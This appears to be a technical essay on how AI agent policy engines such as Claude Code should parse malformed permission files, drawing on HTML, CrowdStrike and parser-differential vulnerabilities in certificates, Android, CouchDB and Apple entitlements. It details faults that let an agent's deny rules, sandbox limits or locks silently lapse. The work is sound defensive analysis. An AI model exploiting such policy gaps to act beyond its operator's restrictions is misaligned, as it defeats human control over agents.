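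Errors remained common even with defined recovery. Coding Horror's *It's a Malformed World* reports an early check by Hickson that found syntax errors in 626,575 of 667,416 HTML files, or about 94%. In September 2026, *2 of the Global Top 200 Websites Use Valid HTML* (Meiert, 2026) found two valid home pages among 200 of the most visited sites, with a median of 27 errors. These sites had professional developers and free checking tools. A browser that rejected invalid pages would be useless, which is a strong practical argument for tolerance in a format with billions of existing files, but agent policy formats don't have that history yet.

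Browsers' tolerance of malformed HTML did not make the web safe either. Attackers have used browsers' repairs to get harmful content past filters meant to remove it. Hantke and Stock found at least one HTML violation that attackers could exploit on over 68% of the more than 23,000 popular domains they examined. They want to remove the tolerance gradually, and estimate that automatic tools could quickly correct up to 46% of the violations.

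A policy standard could borrow the HTML5 approach and require every engine to turn `"deny": "read:.env"` into a one-item list. All engines would then parse the string the same way, and a checker could show the operator the result beforehand. But they could still all misread what the operator meant. If the string held two file names, for example, every engine would make the same wrong list. The browser makers also needed five to six and a half years to get from the first draft to conforming releases, when a small group of companies controlled most of the market.

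### When the file is newer than the program

Allman's main defence of tolerance is that formats change and people don't update all their machines at once. If version 1 programs of a protocol require an unused packet field to be zero, version 2 can't use that field for a new option without breaking them. Version 1 programs that ignore the field can't offer the new option, but they still handle everything else.

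An old release that rejects unknown keys accepts a policy file only if it recognises every key in the file. One that ignores unknown keys enforces the keys it recognises and drops the rest. If a format only ever adds keys, an organisation whose programs reject unknown keys can't use a new key until every machine has the release that introduced it.

That gap arises easily in Claude Code. Anthropic offers a "latest" channel and a "stable" channel, which is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major faults. The administrator setting `disableRemoteControl`, which turns off Remote Control, requires version 2.1.128, and another setting requires 2.1.133. Claude Code also watches its settings files and applies most changes to running sessions, so a colleague's edit can introduce a key that the running version doesn't recognize in the middle of a task.

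Suppose an organisation has 100 machines, 70 on the new release and 30 on an older stable release. Its administrator adds `disableRemoteControl`, which only the new release recognises, to a shared policy. If the older programs ignore the key, 70 machines get the new restriction immediately and the other 30 keep enforcing all the old ones. If the older programs refuse to start, 30 people have no agent until they update. If the older programs reject the file but start anyway, 30 machines lose every rule in it. This example is hypothetical, not a reported failure.

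| Key that the program doesn't recognise | Program ignores the key | Program rejects the file and stops | Program rejects the file and runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key that adds a feature | The feature is missing | No agent | Every rule is lost |
| New key that adds a restriction | One restriction is missing | No agent | Every rule is lost |
| Misspelled name of an old restriction | One restriction is missing | No agent, but the operator finds the typo | Every rule is lost |

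Ignoring the key is at least as good as rejecting the file and carrying on in every row, so there is little reason to use a strict parser that fails open here. Choosing between ignoring the key and stopping is harder, because an old program can't distinguish the three cases. Stopping is clearly too much for a missing feature but clearly useful for a typo.

The schema doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic updates the published version only periodically, so it can lag behind the newest releases, and an operator who rejected every file that failed it would sometimes reject valid policies. LangSec's remedy is a complete specification, but when a product has frequent releases, even a published specification that the vendor maintains can be out of date.

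Advocates of strictness can answer that the operator should update the machines before changing the policy. That works where one administrator controls both, but not for a shared project file that contributors read with whatever release they have installed. Claude Code's `minimumVersion` setting wouldn't solve this by itself, because it stops updates from installing anything older than a chosen version but doesn't upgrade an old installation.

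### Loading skills written for other agents

The clearest official advice to parse leniently in agent software concerns skills. A skill is a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file, which has a short YAML header followed by instructions in ordinary text. The specification for the shared skill format sets strict rules for a skill's name. *How to add skills support to your agent*, a developer guide from Agent Skills, the project behind the format, deliberately relaxes those rules.

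| Fault | What the guide recommends |
|---|---|
| The name doesn't match the folder | Warn and load the skill |
| The name exceeds 64 characters | Warn and load the skill |
| The description is missing or empty | Skip the skill and log the error |
| The program can't parse the YAML at all | Skip the skill and log the error |

The guide separates the two responses based on how agents use the files. At the start of a session, the agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it loads the full instructions when a task seems to match. A skill with a long name still works, but without a description the model has no basis for matching it to a task. The guide also tells developers to record problems where users can find them and not to block a skill over cosmetic faults.

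Agent Skills suggests repairing unquoted YAML values that contain a colon, as in `description: Use this skill when: the user asks about PDFs`. The second colon makes the line invalid, though some parsers accept it. Agent Skills recommends that the program put quotation marks around the value, or convert it to a YAML block scalar (a form for indented blocks of text), and then parse the file again. The reason it gives is compatibility, since people write skills for one agent, whose parser accepts the colon, and then use them with another.

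Thomson and Schinazi warn about this sequence, in which one tolerant program forces the others to tolerate the same error. The guide's leniency seems to rest on the view that this does little harm, which is probably right for a description, because the repair has one plausible result. The guide's rule for duplicate names is riskier. When two skills in the same scope share a name, a program may use either the first or the last one it finds, as long as it is consistent and logs a warning. Two agents that both follow the guide can therefore load different instructions under one name.

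None of this automatically applies to restrictions. An agent that skips a faulty skill may do a task badly because it lacks some instructions, but an agent that skips a faulty deny rule can do something the operator prohibited. The guide's test of whether a fault is cosmetic also works less well for a policy, because one wrong letter in a name can determine whether a rule matches anything.

Even a skill can widen permissions or carry restrictions, though. Agent Skills recommends letting the model read files in skill folders without asking for confirmation, so loading a skill can expand what the agent may read. For that reason among others, a program should consider loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Some skills also carry a flag that stops the model from activating them on its own. If that flag is malformed, a restriction has failed to parse,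 and the list of faults doesn't cover that case.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The remaining argument for leniency is availability, the need for software to keep working. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, installs a sensor on each customer's computer. On Windows, the sensor includes a driver that runs in the kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends sensors new detection rules in data files that it classes as configuration, not code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

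CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two programs that read the same rules. The content validator checked each file before release, and the content interpreter, inside the sensor, applied the rules to activity on the computer. For rules about messages between Windows programs, the validator relied on a definitions file that listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20.

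The mismatch dated from a sensor release in February 2024, but it did no harm at first. Every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the interpreter never read it. One of two new rules on 19 July required a particular value there. The validator expected 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The interpreter then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which took it past the end of the list in memory and crashed the system.

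CrowdStrike didn't count the affected machines in its analysis, but This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* reports that millions of Windows devices were affected. By 29 July, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

Supporters of lenient parsing can take this as evidence that a security program that stops working can do great harm without any attacker, especially when one file reaches every machine at once. An administrator who sends a single policy to a whole company takes a similar risk if the engine refuses to start on any error. Claude Code's `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting poses a related risk, because a failed fetch stops the program even when it has a cached copy. Amazon's policy language Cedar is designed to skip a rule that raises an error and keep going.

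Advocates of strict parsing can reasonably reply that the interpreter accepted a file it couldn't process and didn't check the number of inputs. The crash happened because two readers disagreed, which is the danger that exact parsing is meant to remove. CrowdStrike doesn't use the term parser differential, but its summary of the causes starts with the mismatch between 21 inputs and 20. A sensor that compared the two numbers when the file arrived could have rejected it and kept the previous rules.

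Most of the repairs support that reply. CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply 21 inputs and added a check on that number to its build process. It also made the interpreter check the size of the input list before reading from it. The validator now accepts only rules that allow any value in the 21st field, which protects sensors that still supply 20. The company also began releasing rules in stages, starting with small groups of machines, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Staged release would help with either kind of parser, because it limits how many machines receive a bad file before someone notices.

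The availability argument still holds in a narrower form. A strict sensor would still have needed a safe fallback after rejecting the file, because a driver that halted the machine on a failed check would have caused the same outage. Strict checking before release can also encourage people to release too widely. In a press release, CrowdStrike (2024) listed trust in the validator's checks among the reasons for deploying the rules. An operator could make the same mistake with a policy file if the checker follows the newest schema but some agents still use an older release.

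## The case for letting errors only tighten a policy

A program can also keep running on a faulty policy file without letting the fault give the agent more freedom than the author intended. Under this third position, the program ignores a permission it cannot read, and if it cannot read a prohibition, it suspends the permissions that the prohibition was meant to limit. It warns the operator, and the agent continues with whatever the readable part still clearly allows. Routers do much the same when they treat a damaged BGP route as withdrawn.

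If errors can only tighten a policy, a typo neither removes a restriction nor stops every machine in a company. Claude Code's rules for managed settings, the ones administrators deploy, are a good example of how far this works in practice. Anthropic changed many of these rules between August and November 2026, and its documentation lists the faults that still loosen a policy.

### Permissions as sets

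Under this position, every action the engine permits after reading a damaged file must be one that the author meant the agent to take without asking.

Policies with approval prompts need a slightly stronger test. From tightest to loosest, the possible decisions are refuse, ask and allow. For every action, the damaged file must give a decision at least as tight as the intended one. An error that turns a ban into a prompt fails this test, even though *G* hasn't grown, because a person may approve the action.

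A developer can test whether errors only tighten a policy in a given engine by taking a valid policy, damaging a copy (for example, by deleting a bracket or putting a string where a list belongs), and checking the same actions against both. The engine fails if any action gets a looser decision from the damaged copy. The test is possible because the developer knows what the undamaged file meant.

On an operator's machine, the program has only the damaged file, and several different policies could have produced it. The cautious answer is to permit only what all of them permit:

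*G* = *P*(*p*₁) ∩ *P*(*p*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the plausible originals, and *P*(*p*) is the set of actions that policy *p* permits. A file that the parser can't read at all could have contained any ban, so the intersection of these sets is empty and the agent should do nothing. If the file contains `"deny": "read:.env"`, nearly every plausible original bans reading `.env`, and most permit running the tests. But someone has to decide which originals count as plausible, so a program can only approximate the property.

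It also can't catch errors that leave the file valid. If an operator types 50 instead of 5 or accidentally deletes a deny rule, there is no fault to detect. An engine that refuses every action also passes the test, so an operator needs to know how much of *I* is left after the program tightens the policy.

### When suspending the allow rules is enough

Suppose an engine can't read a deny list. Let *D* be the actions the program permits with no rules, *A* the actions the allow rules add, and *N* the actions the deny list forbids. Leaving prompts aside, the policy's author meant to permit (*D* ∪ *A*) \ *N*, which is everything in *D* or *A* that isn't in *N*.

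| Response to an unreadable deny list | What the agent can do | When this stays within the author's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the list | *D* ∪ *A* | Only if the list forbade nothing in *D* or *A* |
| Ignore the list and suspend the allow rules | *D* | Only if the list forbade nothing in *D* |
| Refuse to start | Nothing | Always |

In the example with the missing brackets, the engine asks about any action that no rule covers, so *D* is empty and suspending the allow rules keeps *G* within *I*. But in a program that lets an agent read project files by default, `.env` is already in *D*, so suspending the allow rules does not protect it.

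### Claude Code's rules for managed settings

According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code refuses to start if a managed settings file isn't valid JSON or its top level isn't an object, and it prints an error naming the file. This happens even if the organisation has delivered a valid policy by another route. A damaged macOS configuration profile or an unusable value in the machine-wide Windows registry has the same effect. A missing file isn't an error, and an empty one counts as a policy with no settings.

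If the file parses but breaks the schema, Claude Code skips individual bad entries, such as a malformed permission rule, and warns about each. It then drops any value that is still invalid, unless its key fails closed.

Many of the keys that fail closed are locks, meaning settings with one restrictive value. If Claude Code can't read the value of `disableAutoMode`, for example, it applies the restrictive value and blocks auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of a person. The restriction applies until someone corrects the file, and the warning shows which value is in force. Claude Code also accepts a quoted `"true"` or `"false"` for nearly all true-or-false keys, so a quoted `"false"` doesn't turn on a restriction by accident. It asks the administrator to remove the quotes.

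As long as Claude Code can't read the deny or ask list at all, it suspends the policy's allow rules and the agent's access to any extra directories the policy opened. The administrator's report shows each suspended permission and which list caused the suspension.

The sandbox settings work similarly but react to smaller faults. One invalid entry in the list of blocked network domains suspends the managed list of allowed domains. One invalid entry in either list of forbidden file paths suspends both the readable and the writable paths that the policy granted. Auto mode links its deny lists to its allow list in the same way.

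Claude Code handles errors in ordinary permission rules less strictly. If one entry in a deny list of ten is malformed, it skips that entry, enforces the other nine and leaves every allow rule in place. This can break the subset property. Suppose an administrator allows all commands for a cloud service but forbids the one that deletes storage. If the deny rule is malformed, the agent can delete storage without asking.

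Anthropic may have judged that a single typo in a long permission list shouldn't bring back prompts for everything, but the sandbox rules allow exactly that. The table applies the subset test to the documented behaviour.

| Fault in a managed file | Response | Can the agent do more than the author meant? |
|---|---|---|
| File isn't valid JSON | Refuses to start | No |
| Unreadable lock | Applies the restrictive value | Usually not |
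| Whole deny or ask list unreadable | Withholds the allow rules | Yes, where the defaults permit what the list restricted |
| One bad entry in a sandbox deny list | Withholds the matching allow lists | Yes, where the defaults permit what the entry forbade |
| One bad entry in the permission deny list | Skips the entry and keeps the allow rules | Yes, where an allow rule or a default permits what the entry forbade |

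A policy can also come from a helper program that computes the settings at startup, and Claude Code is stricter with those. It makes the same small repairs but does not start if any schema errors remain. That seems reasonable, since software rather than a person wrote the settings, and a schema error probably means the helper program is broken.

### Files that developers write themselves

Anthropic calls its treatment of user and project files strict, in contrast to its more tolerant treatment of managed files. But when Claude Code rejects a user or project file, the agent can still run without it. One stray comma in a project file that contains only deny rules therefore disables all of them, while the more tolerant rules for managed settings would have stopped the program or kept most of the restrictions.

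In September, Claude Code gained a short way to turn off the credit line it adds to commits, by setting `attribution` to `false`. According to Anthropic's changelog for 23 September, older versions skip any settings file containing that value, so Anthropic advises using the longer form in files shared between versions. Adding this cosmetic preference to a shared project file could therefore disable every deny rule in that file for a colleague on an older version.

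The difference makes some sense given who can repair the file. A developer at the keyboard can usually correct a personal file, and nobody wants a newly downloaded repository to prevent their agent from starting. But this works only if the developer notices the message, and no one is there to read it during a scripted run.

### Faults that loosen the policy

Some managed settings don't fail closed, mostly for stated reasons.

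Two settings limit which versions of Claude Code an organisation permits. When Anthropic (2026) introduced them, it said that a version outside the range exits at startup with a message to update. If Claude Code read an invalid limit as strictly as possible, it would reject every version, and updating wouldn't help. It therefore drops the limit, so that a bad policy "can't prevent Claude Code from starting", as Anthropic's August documentation puts it. This protection is partial, because a missing bracket elsewhere in the same file now stops Claude Code on every machine.

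The switch that disables all hooks is another exception. An administrator may have deployed hooks to block dangerous actions, and treating a garbled value as true would disable them. Claude Code therefore ignores the value and warns, even if it is a quoted `"true"`, which nearly every other true-or-false key accepts.

Claude Code also drops an invalid `failIfUnavailable`, the key that makes it exit if it can't run the sandbox. Anthropic's reason is that an unreadable value should never stop sessions across a whole organisation. But on a machine without the sandbox software, an invalid value would return Claude Code to its default, which as of June was to show a warning and then run commands outside any sandbox.

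The last exception is a policy file that the operating system won't let Claude Code open. If no other administrator source supplies a policy, every session starts without that file's settings, whereas a different kind of read failure, such as a disk error, makes every session exit. Anthropic gives no reason for treating the two differently. An administrator who restricts a policy file to the root account, perhaps as a precaution, would disable the policy completely. The diagnostic commands record the failure, but starting without the policy is hard to reconcile with refusing to start because of one stray comma.

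Setting a key to `null` doesn't count as a fault, because `null` removes the key. A deployment script that writes `null` when it can't find a value would remove a lock without triggering the restrictive fallback.

Hooks can also fail while they run, which the rules for reading files don't cover. By default, an action goes ahead if a command hook times out or can't start. In October Anthropic added an option that blocks the action instead. The same choice arises in other policy engines when a well-formed rule raises an error. Cerbos, for example, offers strict evaluation.

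### What earlier versions did

Most of these protections are recent. According to Anthropic's documentation from the end of August 2026, if a managed file wasn't valid JSON, Claude Code reported the error, ignored the file and continued with settings from the other sources. A syntax error, which now stops the program, therefore removed every restriction in the file.

The August version had special handling for ten keys. It treated an invalid list of permitted MCP servers as empty, so no server could load, and an unreadable login restriction prevented everyone from logging in. Claude Code dropped any other faulty top-level key and enforced the rest. Those other keys included `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes the program ignore permission rules in developers' own files.

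| Version | What changed | What earlier versions did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.267 | Fallbacks for three lists, covering hooks and channel plugins | Dropped the whole list if any entry was invalid |
| 2.1.277 | Fallbacks for the lists of permitted and blocked plugin marketplaces | Dropped the whole list if any entry was invalid |
| 2.1.282 | Locks fail closed as a general rule, and Claude Code repairs permission settings field by field | Applied special handling to particular keys only |
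| 2.1.283 | Claude Code checks each sandbox field separately | Dropped every sandbox field except credentials if one other value was invalid |

The sandbox change had the largest practical effect of the four. Before version 2.1.283, an error in one minor sandbox setting also removed the network and file limits in the same block, even though those limits were correctly written and the program had parsed them.

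On 24 September Anthropic also changed Claude Code on Windows so that it no longer falls back to settings the developer can edit when an administrator's policy is invalid or unreadable. Without this change, a damaged policy could leave the developer it was meant to restrict in control of the settings.

The same thinking has since spread beyond file parsing. On 6 November Anthropic changed what happens when a cloud session moves to another machine. If the new machine can't keep all of the session's deny and ask rules, Claude Code drops the session's allow rules too, so the user may have to approve actions again.

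### The missing brackets again

Suppose an administrator makes the earlier mistake in a managed Claude Code file and writes `"deny": "Read(./.env)"` without square brackets. The file is valid JSON, so the program starts. It can't read the deny list, so it drops that list, suspends the allow rules, and reports that it did both. This is response (d) in the earlier table.

The result for the tests is the same as in that table. The rule that let them run automatically no longer applies, so what happens depends on the session's permission mode. In the default mode, the program prompts for approval. Since 28 September, however, interactive sessions with no configured mode start in auto mode, where the classifier determines whether the tests may run.

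The result for `.env` is worse because Claude Code doesn't normally need an allow rule to read files in the project folder. The prompt that Anthropic added to auto mode in September covers only reads outside the working directories. So reading `.env` is in *D*, the set of actions permitted without any rules. Under the documented rules, the agent could read the passwords without asking unless some other protection stopped it, and withholding the allow rules wouldn't prevent this.

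Under the August rules, the whole permissions block would probably have disappeared because its value failed validation. The effect on `.env` would have been the same, but any lock in that block would also have disappeared, including the one that disables the mode for skipping permission prompts. The newer rules keep that lock.

Closing the remaining gap would mean suspending some default permissions as well as the ones in the file. Claude Code already does this in one case. If an organisation's policy fails to load at startup, sessions on Team and Enterprise plans can't use the web-fetching tool until the policy loads. A similar rule for an unreadable deny list might make the agent ask before reading any file, which would be tedious but would get the administrator's attention. Alternatively, Claude Code could convert the string to a one-item list, which in this case gives exactly the intended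 policy. It could also suspend the allow rules in case the guess was wrong.

### Restrictions with no clear safe direction

The position assumes that a program knows which way is tighter. For an allow rule that is usually obvious, but settings interact.

Turning on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which Anthropic uses as an example of a key with a single restrictive value, can loosen restrictions on an agent as well as tighten them. It stops developers from granting their agents extra permissions, but it also makes Claude Code ignore the deny and ask rules in developers' own files. Anthropic advises administrators to copy any of those rules they rely on into the managed policy. Suppose an administrator meant to leave the setting off and wrote `"no"`. Claude Code would read the invalid value as true and ignore a developer's personal ban on reading a secrets folder, so the error would widen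 what that developer's agent can do.

Hooks have the same problem. An invalid value for the setting that disables all hooks isn't treated as true, because that might remove a safeguard. But the August table treated an invalid `allowManagedHooksOnly` as true, which can stop a developer's own protective hooks from running. Anthropic's choices are defensible if the administrator's safeguards matter more than the developer's, but that is a decision about authority, which doesn't follow from the subset property.

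Removing an allow list can either tighten or loosen a policy. In Claude Code's permission rules, removing an allow list takes permissions away. Removing the list of permitted MCP servers lifts a restriction, so Claude Code has to treat a faulty server list as empty. A program that applied the same rule to every allow list would therefore get one of these cases wrong.

The strictest way to handle a wholly invalid deny list of MCP servers is to block every server. According to the August documentation, Claude Code instead dropped the list with a warning, because blocking everything would affect servers that the policy never named. This puts availability ahead of the subset property. An administrator who had blocked one dangerous server might reasonably prefer losing access to every server for an hour over having that one unblocked.

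Some settings have no clearly stricter direction. A short retention period for session records protects privacy, while a long one preserves evidence if an agent does damage. The subset property doesn't determine how a parser should handle a malformed number in such a setting.

Tight readings can shut out people who should have access, even when they satisfy the property. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) lists a December fix for a managed login restriction that refused an organisation's own members because the administrator had typed the organisation's identifier in capital letters. The error did not give any agent extra permissions.

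### How many rules this takes

An engine that refuses to start on any invalid configuration, as the open-source agent OpenClaw does, has one rule for operators to remember. Claude Code's approach needs separate rules for syntax errors, unreadable files, bad entries, locks, quoted values, paired lists and a set of named exceptions. To predict the effect of a typo, an administrator has to know which block it is in, because one malformed deny entry suspends the allow list in the sandbox settings but not in the permission rules.

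The rules also vary by release. Suppose an organisation runs versions 2.1.282 and 2.1.283 on different machines, and its policy contains one invalid sandbox value. The older version drops almost the whole sandbox block, while the newer one repairs a single field, so the same file creates a parser differential within one product. A separate checker would have to copy these rules for each version in use to determine what the agent could do under a faulty policy. Rejecting the file before distributing it would be far simpler.

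Unknown keys are even harder to handle. A program can apply a lock's restrictive value only if it recognises the lock's name, so it can't do this when the name is misspelled. To ensure it never loosened the policy, the program would have to treat every unknown key as a possible restriction and suspend all permissions. Organisations that upgrade gradually would then face nearly the same stoppages as they would with strict parsing.

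Changes to Anthropic's gateway, a server through which organisations can distribute policies, show the same pressure. In early September Anthropic made the gateway refuse to start if a policy for its desktop application had a misspelled field in certain nested entries. In October it made the gateway accept unfamiliar desktop policy keys with a warning, so that new desktop settings wouldn't require a gateway upgrade. As a result, a misspelled key at that level also produces only a warning.

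### When work continues and nobody reads the warning

An error that stops a program gets fixed quickly, but a warning depends on someone reading it. With managed settings, an interactive session shows the warning in a startup dialog to the developer, who usually can't edit the administrator's file. A scripted run prints a summary to its error output. The `claude doctor` command lists every invalid entry, but someone has to run it on that machine.

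Users can also miss or ignore warnings. Since 26 October, Anthropic has shown startup warnings about permission rules only once per user until the rule changes. That should reduce irritation, but a developer who closes the message won't see it again unless the rule changes. The December release notes collected by Releasebot include a fix for a bug in the VS Code extension that had let usage and error banners replace the warning about a broken settings file. Administrators whose editors flag valid new settings as errors may also learn to distrust warnings.

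Withholding permissions after an error makes the error easier to notice than skipping a deny rule does. If the allow rules stop working, developers see new prompts and complain to the administrator, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would expect. When Claude Code skips one bad deny entry and keeps the allow rules, everything works as usual and the warning is the only sign of the error. Auto mode weakens this advantage because the classifier may approve actions that the withheld rules used to permit, in which case nobody notices a change.

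Anthropic has made faults somewhat easier to find. Until 3 September, Claude Code silently ignored permission rules with stray text after the closing bracket. It now reports them as invalid, so an administrator can find out about the fault, although a deny rule of that kind still forbids nothing. Later that month Anthropic added a telemetry event that records which managed sources a session used. An organisation can collect this centrally instead of relying on developers to pass on a message, and an administrator could use it to spot machines that never received the policy. However, the changelog lists only the sources, the state of any helper program and, optionally, redacted settings as the event's contents, and doesn't mention the entries that Claude Code dropped.

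## Have disagreeing parsers opened real security holes?

Parser differentials can cause harm without an attacker, as in the CrowdStrike crash, but the five cases here were worse because they opened security holes, all since fixed. In each, one program ran a security check on a file or message, another program acted on it, and the two disagreed about what it contained. Attackers exploited two of these flaws. For the most recent, in software that connects AI applications to tools, the advisories describe only what might have happened.

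None of the five involves an agent's policy file. Apple's case comes closest, because its file granted permissions to apps.

### Website certificates

A browser uses a certificate to confirm that an encrypted connection has reached the right website. The certificate, in a format called X.509, ties the site's name to an encryption key. The site's owner applies for it from a certificate authority, a company whose signature browsers accept. The authority reads the name in the application and checks that the applicant controls it, usually by emailing the contacts on record for the domain. The browser reads the name again when someone visits the site.

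Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, reported several ways the two readings could differ. One involved the null character, which is invalid in a host name but marks the end of text in some programming languages. According to Mozilla's *Compromise of SSL-protected communication* (2009), most authorities checked the part of the name after the null character, while most browsers used only the part before it. The owner of an unimportant domain could therefore obtain a certificate that browsers accepted as a bank's.

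An attacker with such a certificate and a way to divert the victim's traffic could read and alter encrypted communication. Moxie Marlinspike, who reported the flaw independently, pointed out that Firefox protected its own security updates in the same way, so an attacker could also have delivered malicious updates.

The paper also describes disagreements with other causes. If a certificate listed several site names, the OpenSSL library usually returned the first, Microsoft's library accepted all of them, and Firefox's accepted only the last. Microsoft's library also miscalculated very large numbers in field identifiers, so it could mistake another field for the site name.

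Mozilla announced its fix for the null character flaw on 1 August 2009, and Microsoft followed on 13 October. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerabilities in Windows CryptoAPI Could Allow Spoofing* (2009), the update made Windows reject any certificate name containing a null character, which is an example of strict parsing. Someone had already published demonstration code, but Microsoft had no reports of attacks on its customers.

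Kaminsky and colleagues regretted that browser makers, library makers and certificate authorities all had to make repairs. For the null character, they assigned specific work only to the library makers, who were probably the right people to do it. By some counts there were over 200 authorities, and a single careless one could undermine every browser that accepted its signature. A browser that rejected names containing the character protected its users whichever authority had signed the certificate. A strict policy engine has the same advantage over a strict scanner, because a file can bypass the scanner.

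Researchers often trace the idea of a parser differential to this paper, but Ali and Smith cite two earlier examples, one in a web shop program in 2000 and one in Internet Explorer in 2003. Both also involved the null character.

### Android packages

An Android app is a ZIP archive that its developer has signed. Before installing it, Android checks that the files match the signature, so nobody can alter an app and pass it off as the original. In February 2013 the security company Bluebox told Google about a way around this check, which Bluebox later called a "master key" vulnerability.

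The ZIP format lets an archive contain two files with the same name. *Subverting Android package verification* (Edge, 2013) explains that Android's verification code used the last of them, while the app itself used the first. An attacker could therefore add malicious code to a genuine app without invalidating its signature.

Ali and Smith trace the difference to the data structures in the two programs. The verifier, written in Java, stored files in a table where a later entry replaced an earlier one with the same name. The installer, written in C, used a table that returned the first match. Both are ordinary choices, and the programmers may never have thought about duplicates. ZIP had no rule for which copy should count. Ali and Smith describe this as one format borrowing from another, since Android needed unique names and ZIP didn't require them. An agent policy format that borrows JSON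 has the same problem with duplicate keys.

The flaw affected every Android version from 1.6 to 4.2, according to *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Bluebox estimated that it affected 900 million devices, SC Magazine reported. The known damage was much smaller. Within weeks of the news, the security company Symantec found two infected apps on Android marketplaces in China, both for booking doctors' appointments. It later counted six, including a card game and a news app.

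The number may be low partly because Google's own store had begun to block packages with duplicate file names. Google said it found no such packages when it started. This strict check worked, but it didn't cover apps that people installed from other sources.

The four-line fix made Android reject duplicate names. Google committed it internally on 18 February, but by 10 July the Galaxy S4 was the only phone reported to have received it. The day after Edge's article appeared, a reader asked in the comments whether the verifier and the extractor differed in any other way. They also differed because of the misread length field that Ali and Smith list among their causes, a separate flaw that rejecting duplicate names did not fix.

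### CouchDB user records

Apache CouchDB is a database that stores its records as JSON. Its user records list each person's roles, including administrator, and CouchDB is designed to stop users from assigning themselves roles.

CouchDB used two JSON parsers, one based on JavaScript and the other on Erlang. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), if a record listed roles twice, CouchDB used the second list to decide whether to accept the record and the first to decide what the new user could do. The rule against assigning roles was correct, but CouchDB applied it only to the second list, so an ordinary user could become an administrator and, with a second flaw, run commands on the server. OSV's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

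Attackers combined the two flaws to install software that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. Trend Micro, a security company, recorded these attacks, which peaked in early February 2018. Apache had released fixed versions the previous November, so the victims were running outdated servers.

Apache fixed the flaw by making the Erlang parser keep the last value, as the JavaScript parser already did. Apache could have rejected duplicate keys, but it chose to define how CouchDB handles them, much as HTML5 defines how browsers handle faulty pages. Existing records with duplicate keys therefore still load. But the fix covers only CouchDB's own two parsers. If an organisation puts its own filter in front of the database and the filter keeps the first value, the filter and the database will disagree as the two parsers once did.

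### Apple's permission files

Third-party iPhone apps run in a container that gives them access to few files and services. An app can get more access through entitlements, which are named permissions that the operating system checks. More than a thousand exist. Until recently, developers listed an app's entitlements in an XML file inside its signature.

Apple makes the final signature for apps in its store, so it controls what they request. When a developer signs an app directly, for example to test it, Apple signs a separate profile that lists the entitlements, or permissions, the app may have. The phone compares the entitlements requested in the app's file with that profile. Organisations often arrange agent policies in the same way, with a project file that grants permissions and an administrator's file that limits what it can grant.

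In *Psychic Paper* (2020), the security researcher Siguza explains how a developer could evade the cap. Siguza counted at least four parsers for these files in iOS. The background program that compared an app's file with the profile used one of them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, and various system services used others when they later checked whether the app held an entitlement. All four gave the same result for valid XML. For slightly malformed XML, the first could skip a passage as a comment while the others read entitlements in it. The app then passed the comparison because it appeared to request no special permissions, but it received them when it ran.

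An app that did this could read and write every file open to the phone's ordinary user account and contact hundreds of drivers and services that it normally couldn't reach. It didn't gain control of the kernel or the root account. Siguza used a reliable exploit for the hole in security research for more than three years before Apple closed it in 2020. Siguza's write-up doesn't mention criminals using it.

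Such a flaw is hard to find by reviewing one program at a time. Siguza couldn't identify any single piece of code as the bug and called the problem "a system-spanning design flaw." The same would apply to an agent's policy file, since a scanner and an engine could each pass a careful review and still interpret the file differently.

The case also shows a limit of the rule that errors may tighten a policy but never loosen it. The rule protects people when the enforcing program follows it. But if a checker leaves out a permission it can't read, the file looks safer than it is, and an engine that can read the passage will then grant the permission. Apple's checker detected no error, but it also made a file look safer than it was. A checker should therefore reject an irregular file even if the engine handles it cautiously.

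Apple's entitlements files contain only permissions, so parser disagreement is dangerous when the enforcing program finds more permissions than the checker did. Agent policy files also contain prohibitions, so disagreement is also dangerous when the engine finds fewer deny rules than the checker did.

In 2020, Apple repaired the flaw by adding a new parsing function to the kernel component and the background program, and comparing its output with that of two existing parsers. If the results differ, the phone stops the app. The phone still accepts some malformed XML. Siguza found that the same malformed comments get through when nothing is hidden between them.

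Testing for agreement in this way has a practical advantage over the formal proofs that LangSec asks for, because the phone compares the parsers only on the file it has, and nobody has to prove that they agree on every possible file. However, the test covers only the parsers being compared, and Siguza names just two of the original four. An operator could use the same method for policy files if the agent's own parser is available to run alongside the scanner's.

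### One library with three routines

Apple later moved entitlements from XML to DER, a binary format that allows only one way of encoding each value, starting with iOS 15. It also wrote a single small library to handle DER, with matching copies in the kernel and outside it. Both changes follow the usual advice for avoiding parser differentials.

Fratric (2023) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, had told colleagues that the library contained no vulnerabilities, partly because a single library seemed to leave no room for parsers to disagree. Fratric then noticed that at least three separate routines in the library worked through the list of entitlements. One used each entry's stated length to find the next entry, and the other two ignored that length. The routine that compared an app's entitlements with its profile could therefore miss an entitlement that the kernel later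 found.

The library did run a validation routine first, but that routine was one of the two that ignored the lengths, and the later routines went back to the raw bytes. The LangSec pattern, full recognition before processing, would have avoided this by giving every later routine the same parsed object. A product can therefore have as many interpretations of a file as it has pieces of code that read the raw file, even if they share a library. An agent product could have the same problem if its loader, settings screen and diagnostic command each parsed the policy separately.

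The practical harm was smaller than in 2020. On macOS, Fratric reached functions for managing kernel extensions that even the root account shouldn't be able to use, but didn't build a full exploit. Attempts on iOS 16.1 failed, probably because Apple had already reorganised the code for other reasons. In December 2022 Apple fixed older versions and made the newest ones check that each entry's length matches its contents. This strict validation would have prevented the flaw.

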